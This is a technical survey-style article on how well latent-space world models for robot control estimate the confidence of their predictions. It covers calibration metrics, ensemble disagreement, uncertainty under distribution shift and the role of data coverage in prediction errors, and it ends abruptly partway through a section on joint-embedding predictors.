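# Calibration of confidence in latent-space predictors under distribution shift

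## Latent-space predictors, confidence and calibration

A latent-space predictor is a learned model that forecasts how a compressed representation of a scene will change. A neural network called an encoder reduces each camera image to a vector or a grid of vectors, called the latent state or embedding. The predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and, usually, a proposed action. Together, the encoder and predictor form a world model, which a robot can use to simulate actions before it moves.

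Some of these predictions are wrong, so a robot that acts on them needs a measure of how much to trust each one. This confidence measure is calibrated when it matches how often the predictions are correct. For example, of the predictions given 80 percent confidence, 80 percent come true. Calibration is hard to maintain under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

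The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. Many current models instead return a single predicted state, so their output includes no measure of confidence.

### Encoder, predictor and rollout

Take a robot arm at a table. A camera looks down on a wooden block, and the arm has to push the block onto a mark. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, tested a small world model on a simulated task of this kind, called Push-T. Its two parts are

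zₜ = enc(oₜ) and ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the image at time t, aₜ is the action and the hat marks a prediction. Training uses recorded episodes. The encoder embeds two consecutive images, the predictor receives the first embedding and the action, and the loss is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the second embedding. On its own this loss has a useless solution, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and every prediction is perfect. A second loss term therefore pushes the embeddings towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution.

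To predict more than one step ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. The planner encodes the current image and a goal image that shows the block on the mark. It then rolls the model out under many random action sequences and scores each sequence by the distance between the final predicted state and the goal embedding. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them and repeats, a search known as the cross-entropy method. The arm carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before the program takes a new image and plans again. Because the model computes each state from the previous predicted one, errors accumulate over a rollout, and frequent replanning limits the damage.

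Planning in latent space is faster than planning with generated pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent world model for robot arms, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels. The drawback is that nobody can spot a physical error in a prediction, such as a block passing through a table, by looking at a latent vector.

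Developers measure rollout error on held-out recordings. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) call this imagination error in *RoboJEPA*, and found that it falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows and correlates strongly with planning success. But it is an average over many recordings, so it can't be used to tell when the prediction for a particular push on a particular table will be wrong.

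### What each family of models offers as a confidence signal

Such a warning has to come from a number the system can compute before anyone sees the outcome. Which numbers it can compute depends on the kind of model.

Recurrent state-space models, the design behind the Dreamer line of agents, predict a distribution. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Dreamer, whose state has a deterministic memory hₜ and a random part zₜ made of categorical variables. The encoder, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), produces zₜ from hₜ and the current image xₜ, while the dynamics predictor, p(ẑₜ | hₜ), predicts it from hₜ alone. Training brings the two distributions closer by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A rollout has no images, so the model samples every zₜ from the dynamics predictor.

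If the same push sometimes slides the block and sometimes tips it over, the predicted distribution can represent both outcomes. Its entropy, a standard measure of spread, is the natural confidence signal. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1 percent of a uniform distribution into each categorical variable to prevent spikes in the training loss. The mixture keeps the output from becoming fully deterministic and so sets a minimum entropy, but it does not make the other 99 percent accurate.

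Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer that turns random noise into the next latent state in four steps (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its training objective builds on flow matching, a method for generating samples. Different noise can yield different futures, so the spread of repeated samples could serve as a signal of confidence, but this would require running the model several times for each step.

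Predictors that follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learn by predicting embeddings and do not need to reconstruct the image. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and trains only the predictor. Its notation presents the next state as a draw from a distribution, but the network returns a single point and is trained on the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor jointly, also returns a single point. RoboJEPA does too, but its loss uses absolute differences. Its predictor is the largest of this kind, at 8 billion parameters.

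A short calculation shows why a squared-error predictor offers no confidence signal. Hold the encoder fixed, and for a given state and action let μ be the mean of the next latent state and V its total variance. The expected loss of an output ẑ is

E‖z − ẑ‖² = ‖ẑ − μ‖² + V.

Training can shrink only the first term, so the best output is μ. The outcome's variance, V, adds to the loss but does not appear in the output. Huang (2026) notes in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that when several distinct outcomes are possible, their mean can fall between them. For example, a push square on the block's corner may spin it either way. The predicted embedding is then about halfway between the two outcomes and may not correspond to any real position of the block.

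Minimizing squared error can also be read as fitting a Gaussian with the same variance for every input. On that reading, the model has the same confidence in its prediction for a familiar push as for one unlike anything in the training data. Huang's *VJEPA* (2026) replaces the single predicted embedding with a learned distribution over future embeddings, though *From Generation to Simulation* lists only theory and toy experiments as evidence for VJEPA so far.

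Vision-language-action (VLA) models are robot policies that turn images and a written instruction into motor commands. Some of them express each dimension of a command as a discrete token and compute a probability for every possible token. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to obtain one confidence value. If the tokens chosen for the three dimensions of a push have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.7. These probabilities concern the next motor command, and whether they also predict that the block will reach the mark has to be tested by experiment. Most recent VLA models generate continuous motions by flow matching and have no token probabilities. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, state that such policies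 do not natively quantify uncertainty.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Even a model that outputs a full distribution may leave out part of the uncertainty. If a table has sticky patches that don't show up on camera, the same image and the same push will sometimes lead to a long slide and sometimes to a short one, and more recordings from the same camera would not reduce that spread. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or from information missing in the observations. A model trained only on wooden blocks also has no basis for predicting how a steel block will slide, but recordings of steel blocks would provide one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

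Römer and colleagues give the usual formula for separating the two. Let D be the training data, y the input, x the predicted quantity and θ the parameters of a model that fits the data. Then

epistemic uncertainty = H[p(x | y, D)] − E_θ H[p(x | y, θ)],

where H is entropy and p(x | y, D) is the average of the predictions of all such models, weighted by how well the data support each. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty that the individual models have on average. If every model predicts that the block will spin left or right with equal chance, the two terms are equal and the epistemic part is zero. If half of the models predict left with certainty and the other half predict right with certainty, the averaged forecast is the same 50–50, but now all of it is epistemic.

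The predicted distribution of a single network therefore cannot show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) interprets the distribution from a recurrent state-space model as representing disturbances that the robot cannot observe, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, estimate epistemic uncertainty by training five additional one-step predictors on the latent states of such a model and measuring how much their predictions differ.

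### Calibration and detection

For an event that either happens or does not, such as the block reaching the mark, let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let C be the stated confidence. Perfect calibration means

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1.

Three measures of departure from this ideal are common, and Zollo and Zemel use all of them for robot policies. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N trials into bins B of similar confidence and averages the gap between the success rate and the mean confidence in each bin:

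ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)² over all trials. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the mean of −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. A failed trial adds at most 1 to the Brier sum, but its contribution to the NLL grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1.

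Suppose the arm makes ten pushes. The system outputs 0.9 before five of them, and four of those succeed. It outputs 0.6 before the other five, and two succeed. With one bin for each value, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is 0.225 and the NLL is 0.65.

Detection is how well the same numbers separate failures from successes. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Here, lower confidence means a higher score. The ten pushes contain 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the lower confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, and a tie counts half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The table compares this forecast with three alternatives for the same ten outcomes.

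| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five pushes, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.200 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for each success, 0.95 for each failure | 0.39 | 0.361 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

A constant forecast of 0.6 matches the overall success rate, so it is calibrated, and it detects nothing. The last forecast ranks every failure below every success, yet an operator who took its 0.95 at face value would be wrong each time. Moving from the first row to the second corrects the probabilities without changing the order of the trials. (Ten trials serve only to show the arithmetic. A system with a true success rate of 90 percent would still fail at least once in five pushes about 41 percent of the time.)

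The error in a predicted latent state is its distance from the actual state, rather than a simple success or failure. For continuous predictions like these, calibration means that the stated intervals contain the stated share of outcomes. If a model outputs a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, about 68 percent of outcomes should fall within one σ of the mean and about 95 percent within two. For an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, one can check each coordinate this way, or count how often the actual embedding falls within a ball around the predicted one. Calibrated intervals can still be too wide to be useful, for example if they include every place on a table where a sliding block might stop.

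Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found that a released robot model's uncertainty estimate ranked its errors well but was poorly calibrated. The model predicts the body and joint readings of a four-legged robot, so it has no image encoder, and its uncertainty estimate is the spread among five predictors. At 100 steps, the spread had a Spearman correlation of +0.90 with the errors, where +1 means identical order. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, against the 68 percent that calibration requires. A planner could use such a spread to compare two candidate pushes, but not to enforce a rule such as "stop if the block may miss the mark by more than two centimetres". The result covers one robot, one gait and one dataset.

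### Three kinds of distribution shift

A system can also be calibrated on its test data and lose that calibration in use. How this happens depends on what has changed.

A distribution shift may affect only the observations. Different lighting, a moved camera or a repainted block alters the image while the physics of the push stays the same. The encoder maps the altered image to a different embedding, and the predictor starts from that embedding. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a practical case in which V-JEPA 2-AC ran, without further training, on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the model's robot training data.

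The robot may also reach states or take actions that the data-collecting policy rarely or never produced. For example, if the person who recorded the training pushes always pushed slowly, a planner searching for the quickest route to the mark may choose fast pushes, although each camera image looks familiar. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect with a fixed DINO-WM predictor and 192 recorded transitions from a real Franka arm picking, pushing and folding. They drew a calibration sample that favoured small movements and set an error threshold to include 90 percent of outcomes, using conformal prediction, which derives thresholds from held-out errors. On test samples that favoured large movements, coverage fell to 82, 69 and 55 percent as the imbalance grew. The calibration and test samples came from the same 192 transitions, so only the proportions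 had changed. A planner in use can also choose actions that the recordings do not contain.

Finally, the task may be new. A VLA model takes the instruction as an input, so a model trained on pushing blocks receives an unfamiliar input when it is asked to stack them. For a planner with a goal image, the physics is the same, but the new goal may lead it into states that few recordings cover. According to Römer and colleagues, pretrained policies can do well on some new tasks and fail completely on others, and a shift in the observations alone is not a reliable sign of failure. For example, an unfamiliar tablecloth may be harmless, but a steel block painted to look like wood may ruin the prediction even though it seems familiar.

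### High uncertainty and false confidence

Each of these shifts can take a robot into an under-represented region, a part of the state-action or embedding space with few training examples. Epistemic uncertainty should be high there, and it often is.

Uncertainty can also fall while the predictions are still wrong. Berger and colleagues report evidence that, in recurrent state-space models, rollouts that begin in unfamiliar states drift towards familiar parts of the latent space, where the five predictors agree again even though the predicted motion departs from the real one. A planner that relied on this agreement would select a bad push.

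## Why uncertainty stays high where training data are sparse

High uncertainty in an under-represented region is often correct, because a few examples aren't enough to determine what happens there. It can also persist because training neglects those examples, because the encoder never learned to represent the region, or because the uncertainty score is responding to randomness or fast motion.

### What a sound estimate does

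A small Bayesian example shows how uncertainty should depend on the number of examples. Let μ be the average distance that a block slides after a certain kind of push. Before any data arrive, the belief about μ is a Gaussian with variance 1. Each recorded slide equals μ plus random noise, also with variance 1. In this setting the inverse variances add: the prior contributes 1 and each example contributes 1. After n examples, the variance of the belief about μ is therefore

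Var(μ | n examples) = 1 / (1 + n).

If the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the variance of an estimated average is 1/(n + 1) after n examples, which is 0.33 after 2 examples and 0.01 after 100. With 100 slow pushes and 2 fast ones in the training set, a sound estimate therefore has about 34 times as much variance for the average fast push as for the average slow push. High uncertainty about fast pushes is then correct, and only more fast pushes should reduce it.

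A prediction of the next single slide must also include the noise, so its variance is 1 + 1/(1 + n). That is 1.33 for fast pushes and 1.01 for slow ones, a difference of only about 30 percent. A score based on the total spread of outcomes can therefore miss a sparse region that the epistemic part would show clearly.

Neural networks roughly follow this pattern. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that the epistemic uncertainty of image models fell as the training set grew and was considerably higher on test images far from the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same.

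When data are very scarce, adding more can raise epistemic uncertainty instead of lowering it. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) trained ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and derived epistemic uncertainty from the differences between their outputs. Uncertainty rose as the subset grew to about a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found no steady decline with more data in tests on small networks.

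*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a possible reason. The spread between separately trained networks came mostly from their random seeds, and much less from which examples the training set contained, even with 5 percent of CIFAR-10. Such a spread does not measure how many training examples are nearby, and it may be too low in the sparsest regions.

### Why further training may not help

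More training on the same recordings adds no examples, so most of the epistemic uncertainty should remain. Training can also leave errors that the existing examples could correct, because the loss is an average and a rare region has little weight in it. Suppose 1 percent of the recorded pushes are fast, with a squared error of 1.0, and the rest are slow, with an error of 0.1. The average loss is 0.109. Eliminating the error on fast pushes would lower it by 0.01, and a 10 percent improvement on slow pushes would lower it by about as much.

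Some networks output a variance σ² along with the mean μ, and for them the imbalance can be worse. The usual loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

and its gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ². For a given error, the best σ² equals the squared error. Once the variance reaches that value, the size of the gradient is 1/|y − μ|, so larger errors produce weaker corrections. An error of 0.1 on a slow push gives a gradient of 10, while an error of 2 on a fast push gives 0.5. With a plain squared-error loss, ½(y − μ)², the gradients would be 0.1 and 2, and the fast push would get the stronger correction.

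In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. After 10 million updates with the likelihood loss, the network had not fitted part of the curve, whereas squared-error training reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. In a simulated task with a sliding object, the network effectively skipped some examples during training and assigned them high variance. These examples captured physical interactions, so they were the most important to predict.

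The proposed remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant during differentiation. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 removes the variance from this gradient. With β at 0.5, prediction error fell by about 41 percent on a simulated pick-and-place task and by two thirds on the sliding object.

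*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022), a later reply, tested isolated examples directly by placing one point on each side of a dense group of 498. Under the ordinary loss, the predicted variance at one of these points rose quickly and the predicted mean never reached it. A β of 0.5 only partly fixed this. The mean reached both points with a β of 1 and with the paper's proposed method, which trains the mean with squared error and keeps the variance loss from changing the layers that the two outputs share.

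Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Homoscedasticity* that the problem grows in datasets with many rare cases, because rare cases tend to have the largest errors. On one dataset for estimating age from faces, their method reduced the average error from 13.4 to 9.9 years for ages with fewer than 20 training images. But the comparison model used plain squared error, and the new method also gives rare ages more weight, so the result does not isolate the effect of the variance gradient.

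A large network can instead become overconfident. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes networks that fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Their training errors shrink to zero, and so do their predicted variances, even for isolated examples. Changing the loss may not prevent this overconfidence. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), β-NLL and a loss adapted from Stirn and colleagues both left a model overconfident because they still fit the variance to errors on the training examples.

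A variance output does not always harm the mean, and *Halo* (2026) presents evidence that it can improve forecasts. The gradient effect is therefore a risk in models that learn a variance. It does not arise in DINO-WM or LeWorldModel, which have no variance output.

### A large test in simulation

The most direct study of sparse data in world models is Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They call a rollout a hallucination when it looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics, and they conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue".

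The MMBench2 dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. It has 65,600 recorded trajectories with their actions and rewards, and each task has a live simulator for collecting more. The behaviour ranges from random actions to expert policies and human play. The training set covers 200 tasks, and the other 10 serve as unseen tasks. Every training task has 260 episodes, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 largest tasks account for 26 percent of the frames and the 20 smallest for 0.7 percent.

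On these data Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4. Its tokenizer consists of the encoder and a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. They trained the tokenizer first and then froze it while training the dynamics model, which is the latent-space predictor. They found three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual:** the tokenizer distorts the scene before any prediction takes place. For example, it may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training set, a case of feature collapse.
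- **Action-marginalized:** the predicted future barely changes when the action changes.
- **Scene-diverging:** a rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

To predict these failures, they compute three signals from the trained model, with no labels or extra networks. The *round-trip residual* decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the change:

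u_r = ‖ẑ − enc(dec(ẑ))‖.

If the decoder can't render the predicted state faithfully, the state that comes back will differ.

*Flow instability*, u_f, uses the way the dynamics model turns noise into a latent state over several steps. At each step k the model has a current estimate x̂ₖ of the final result. The signal measures how far the estimate moves from one step to the next, averaged over the second half of the steps:

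u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖.

The *inter-seed variance*, u_s, repeats the prediction from N different noise samples, with the same history and action, and measures the spread of the results around their mean z̄:

u_s = (1/N) Σ ‖ẑᵢ − z̄‖².

All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, even if the model predicts the motion well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by m, the typical change in the latent state per time step:

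u_norm = u / m.

Suppose a fast scene has a raw uncertainty signal of u = 0.10 and motion of m = 0.50, while a slow scene has u = 0.05 and m = 0.05. The fast scene has the higher raw signal, but dividing u by m gives 0.2 for the fast scene and 1.0 for the slow one, so the slow scene is more uncertain relative to its motion.

Normalization does not remove the effect of real randomness. Hansen and Wang treat inter-seed variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but all the samples come from one model, so u_s also includes aleatoric uncertainty and can stay high no matter how much training data there is.

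### How well the signals predict errors

Hansen and Wang compared the signals with rollout quality on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. They measured quality as the improvement in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image similarity in decibels, over a baseline that repeats the last frame. All three normalized signals had a Spearman correlation with this improvement of about 0.80 in magnitude, with higher uncertainty corresponding to worse rollouts.

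Another test measured how well the signals identify tasks on which the model fails, using two failure labels. The first marks tasks where shuffling the actions raises the one-step error by less than 10 percent, so the model largely ignores the action. The second marks tasks where the rollout is no better than repeating the last frame. The table gives the AUROC for each label.

| Score | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
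|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, normalized | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, normalized | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, normalized | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, raw | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion (m) alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone identifies divergent scenes nearly as well as the three signals. When little moves, a baseline that repeats the last frame is hard to outperform, and dividing by a small m also raises the normalized signal. Some of the 0.80 correlation may therefore reflect differences in motion rather than in what the model has learned.

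The correlation also pools sequences from 200 tasks. A signal could be lower on easy tasks than on hard ones and still fail to identify the bad predictions within a single task. A robot that always pushes blocks needs a signal that ranks predictions within that task, which the pooled correlation does not measure.

The two scores closest to a direct measure of coverage perform worst on divergent scenes. The number of frames is barely better than chance, but it is a crude measure, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover little. Maps of four tasks support the coverage claim better, because they show that the round-trip residual is highest near the edge of the states in the training data.

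### Changing the data

Experiments that change the training data are a stronger test than correlations. Hansen and Wang first changed only how often training samples each task. A task with 25-step episodes gets about 0.03 percent of the training samples when frames are drawn uniformly, but 0.5 percent, about 15 times as much, when tasks are drawn uniformly. They call uniform task sampling coverage-aware training, and used it to train the tokenizer and the dynamics model for 30,000 further steps each.

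On average across the 200 tasks, the improvement over the last-frame baseline was 0.88 decibels larger than the original model's, and all three uncertainty signals fell. Extra training alone does not explain the whole gain. The dynamics model also trained for 30,000 more steps when only the tokenizer used the new sampling, but its sensitivity to actions barely changed. Sensitivity rose clearly when the dynamics model used the new sampling.

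Reweighting can't supply examples that the dataset lacks. Hansen and Wang therefore collected new trajectories for the 10 unseen tasks using several methods, with 50 trajectories per task from each method. In the curiosity method, the world model generates candidate trajectories, and the simulator runs the one with the highest predicted round-trip residual. They then trained the model further on a mix of the unseen tasks and 10 familiar ones. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

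| New data | Parts trained | Reconstruction PSNR (dB) | Gain over last frame (dB) | Normalized residual | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 3.77 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Dynamics only | 17.21 | −11.29 | 4.17 | not given |
| Random actions | Tokenizer and dynamics | 35.81 | +2.66 | 1.20 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | Tokenizer and dynamics | 36.05 | +3.00 | 1.14 | 0.325 |
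| Expert policy | Tokenizer and dynamics | 35.86 | +2.84 | 1.13 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Tokenizer and dynamics | 37.11 | +3.89 | 1.00 | 0.362 |
| All combined | Tokenizer and dynamics | 37.91 | +4.02 | 0.98 | 0.390 |

The two rows for random actions use the same kind and amount of data. Training only the dynamics model left the residual at 4.17, slightly above its starting value. Training the tokenizer as well reduced it to 1.20. Uncertainty stayed high in the first case, even though the region now had data, because the frozen tokenizer had never learned to represent that region.

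The dynamics model did learn something from the new data, since shuffling its actions now raised the one-step error by 73 percent, up from 29 percent. But the residual and the image comparison both pass through the tokenizer, so neither could show much improvement while the tokenizer was frozen. Training the tokenizer made almost no difference on the 10 familiar tasks, where it already worked well. With random-action data, the residual on those tasks was 1.06 whether or not the tokenizer was trained.

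A frozen encoder need not cause this problem if its training data are broad enough. Before further training, the study's tokenizer reconstructed familiar tasks at about 38 decibels and unseen ones at about 17. Wan 2.1 VAE, a tokenizer trained on a far larger dataset, reached between 36 and 37 decibels on both. This comparison covers only image reconstruction, so it does not show that predictions in Wan's latent space would be as accurate.

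Lower uncertainty also did not guarantee better planning. After training on random actions, the residual fell to less than a third of its original value, but the planning score also fell, from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the drop may be due to chance. The curiosity data raised the score to 0.325, about 90 percent of the result with expert or human data.

### How far coverage explains the errors

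Other experiments support a large role for coverage. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained the same latent dynamics model on two sets of robot rollouts, one from an early policy with varied behaviour and one from a later, narrower policy. Both used the same frozen image encoder, so differences in representation could not affect the result. The model trained on the varied data had lower prediction errors on held-out episodes for both tasks at every horizon up to three steps.

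Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, explain why size alone is a poor guide to coverage. They measure how much knowing the action improves a model's prediction of the next state, and prove that this gain cannot exceed

I(A; S′ | S),

the information that the action A carries about the next state S′ once the current state S is known. If an expert always makes the same push from a given position, this quantity is zero there. The recordings then cannot show what a different push would do, however large the model.

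In a simulated pushing task, Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes, chosen to reveal the effects of different actions, to 3,000 expert demonstrations. The resulting model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes in how well the predicted robot followed its commands. Random actions and standard curiosity methods did not consistently improve this measure. They suggest that data collected in these ways can form "islands" too far from the demonstrations to help with the situations in between. So new data have to cover the states and actions that matter for later use.

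Changing the training loss can reduce some prediction errors even when the data stay the same. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained LeWorldModel's predictor with six different losses, keeping the encoder, data and amount of training fixed. Some losses improved its predictions of how outcomes differ between actions, most clearly for a simulated two-joint arm. These improvements can't come from filling a gap in the data. Whether they lead to better planning is unresolved.

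*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise separates failures of coverage from errors that arise despite adequate coverage. The evidence supports that distinction better than it supports the word "inherently". Hansen and Wang show that changing the data can greatly reduce hallucination, but their results also depend on which parts of the model learn from the new data.

Their study also covers only simulated tasks and a single model size, and they leave open whether the findings carry over to larger models or real robots. Models do hallucinate when predicting what real robots will do. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared predicted videos with real executions of the same actions. In one case, a model showed a robot picking up a piece of fruit that the real robot had failed to grasp. To find out whether sparse data caused such an error, researchers would have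 to add real recordings of similar grasps, including failed ones, to the training data and test the model again.

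## Uncertainty from disagreement and predicted variance

Developers can estimate the uncertainty of a latent-space predictor by training several predictors and measuring how much their outputs disagree. They can also vary a random input to one predictor and measure the spread of its outputs, or train an extra output to estimate the chance of a large error. These estimates respond to different causes of error, so a prediction can be wrong even when one of them is low.

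### How an ensemble produces a score

An ensemble is a set of models that learn the same task separately. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add one to a finished world model. The encoder first converts the training recordings into transitions, each made up of a latent state zₜ, an action aₜ and the next latent state zₜ₊₁. K networks with different random starting weights then learn to predict zₜ₊₁ from the other two. Each outputs a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for every coordinate:

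fₖ(zₜ, aₜ) = N(μₖ, Σₖ), for k = 1, …, K.

Because training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, every member should learn to predict a large variance on the table with invisible sticky patches. This variance is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The epistemic part appears as differences between the members' predictions. These predictions differ little where the training set contains many similar pushes, but depend more on the random starting weights where data are sparse.

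The separation is not perfect, since some of the predicted "noise" in a sparse region may really be a failure to fit rare examples.

Seo and colleagues score the uncertainty of the state and action together instead of the predicted next state alone. A world model often maps an unfamiliar transition to a familiar-looking next state, so an uncertainty score based only on that state would be too low.

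### Separating disagreement from noise

The simplest score is the variance of the ensemble's samples. For one coordinate, pick a member at random and draw a value from its Gaussian. The variance of that value is

V = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. The first term is the average predicted noise and the second is the disagreement between the means. A robot that used V to avoid unfamiliar states would also avoid the sticky table, even after thousands of recorded pushes on it.

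Using only the second term removes the predicted noise, but it ignores how large the disagreement is relative to that noise. A gap of four centimetres between two forecasts means a lot if each allows for one centimetre of noise, and much less if each allows for ten. Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which takes this into account:

D = H_α[(1/K) Σ fₖ] − (1/K) Σ H_α[fₖ], with H_α[p] = (1/(1 − α)) ln ∫ p(z)^α dz.

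Like the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty, it subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged forecast, but with Rényi entropy in place of ordinary entropy. As the order α approaches 1, the two entropies coincide. But the ordinary entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, and estimating it by sampling is expensive in a large latent space. At order 2 the integral has an exact form:

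∫ [(1/K) Σ fₖ]² dz = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Σᵢ + Σⱼ).

Each term is a Gaussian density evaluated at one member's mean, so five members require only 25 simple terms.

Take two members with variance 1 whose means are a distance d apart. The integral of the squared density is 1/(2√π) for each member, and the cross term is the same value multiplied by exp(−d²/4). The common factor cancels, leaving

D = −ln[½(1 + exp(−d²/4))].

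This gives 0 at distance 0, 0.12 at distance 1, 0.38 at distance 2 and 0.67 at distance 4. If both members have standard deviation σ, d/σ replaces d. The table compares the three scores.

| Means of the two members | Variance of each member | Total variance | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −2 and 2 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.12 |

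The first two rows have the same total variance, although the members agree completely in one and their predictions hardly overlap in the other. The last two rows have the same variance of the means, although the predicted noise in the third row is large enough to nearly hide the gap between the means.

The divergence between two members with equal variances cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so means 4 apart and means 40 apart score almost the same. It shows whether the forecasts are distinguishable, but not how many centimetres separate them. Forecasts in a latent space can easily approach this limit because small differences across coordinates add up in d. With 400 coordinates and unit variances, a difference of 0.2 per coordinate gives d = 4.

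At order 2 the score can be negative, which never happens with ordinary entropy. Two members with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 20 give −0.29, though their predicted noise levels clearly differ. The effect grows with the number of coordinates. Over 100 coordinates, standard deviations of just 1 and 1.1 give −3.4. Anyone who uses this formula should check how much the members' predicted variances differ.

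### Errors that all members share

Agreement shows that the members make similar predictions, not that the predictions are right. Suppose member k has the error

eₖ = b + rₖ,

where b is common to all members and the rₖ are independent, with mean zero and variance v. The ensemble's average prediction then has an expected squared error of b² + v/K. The spread between the members reflects only v. If b is 3 centimetres and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, the spread suggests an error of about half a centimetre, while the average prediction is off by about three. Adding members reduces v/K and leaves b unchanged.

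The members are likely to share errors because they train on the same recordings with the same loss and, in the design described above, depend on one encoder. If that encoder maps a steel block painted to look like wood to the embedding of a wooden block, every member will predict a long slide. Training a separate encoder for each member would remove one shared cause of error, but it would take much more compute and the gap in the recordings would remain.

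A shared error may also explain how a spread can rank errors well but be far too small, as Singh found for the four-legged robot. If b tends to be large where v is large, the spread will rise where the errors rise without matching their size.

### Random variables inside a joint-embedding model

A single network can represent several outcomes if one of its inputs is random. The original proposal for joint-embedding predictive architectures included a variable z to carry information missing from the context. In I-JEPA, an early version for images, the content of z is fixed, so the predictor gives one output for each input.

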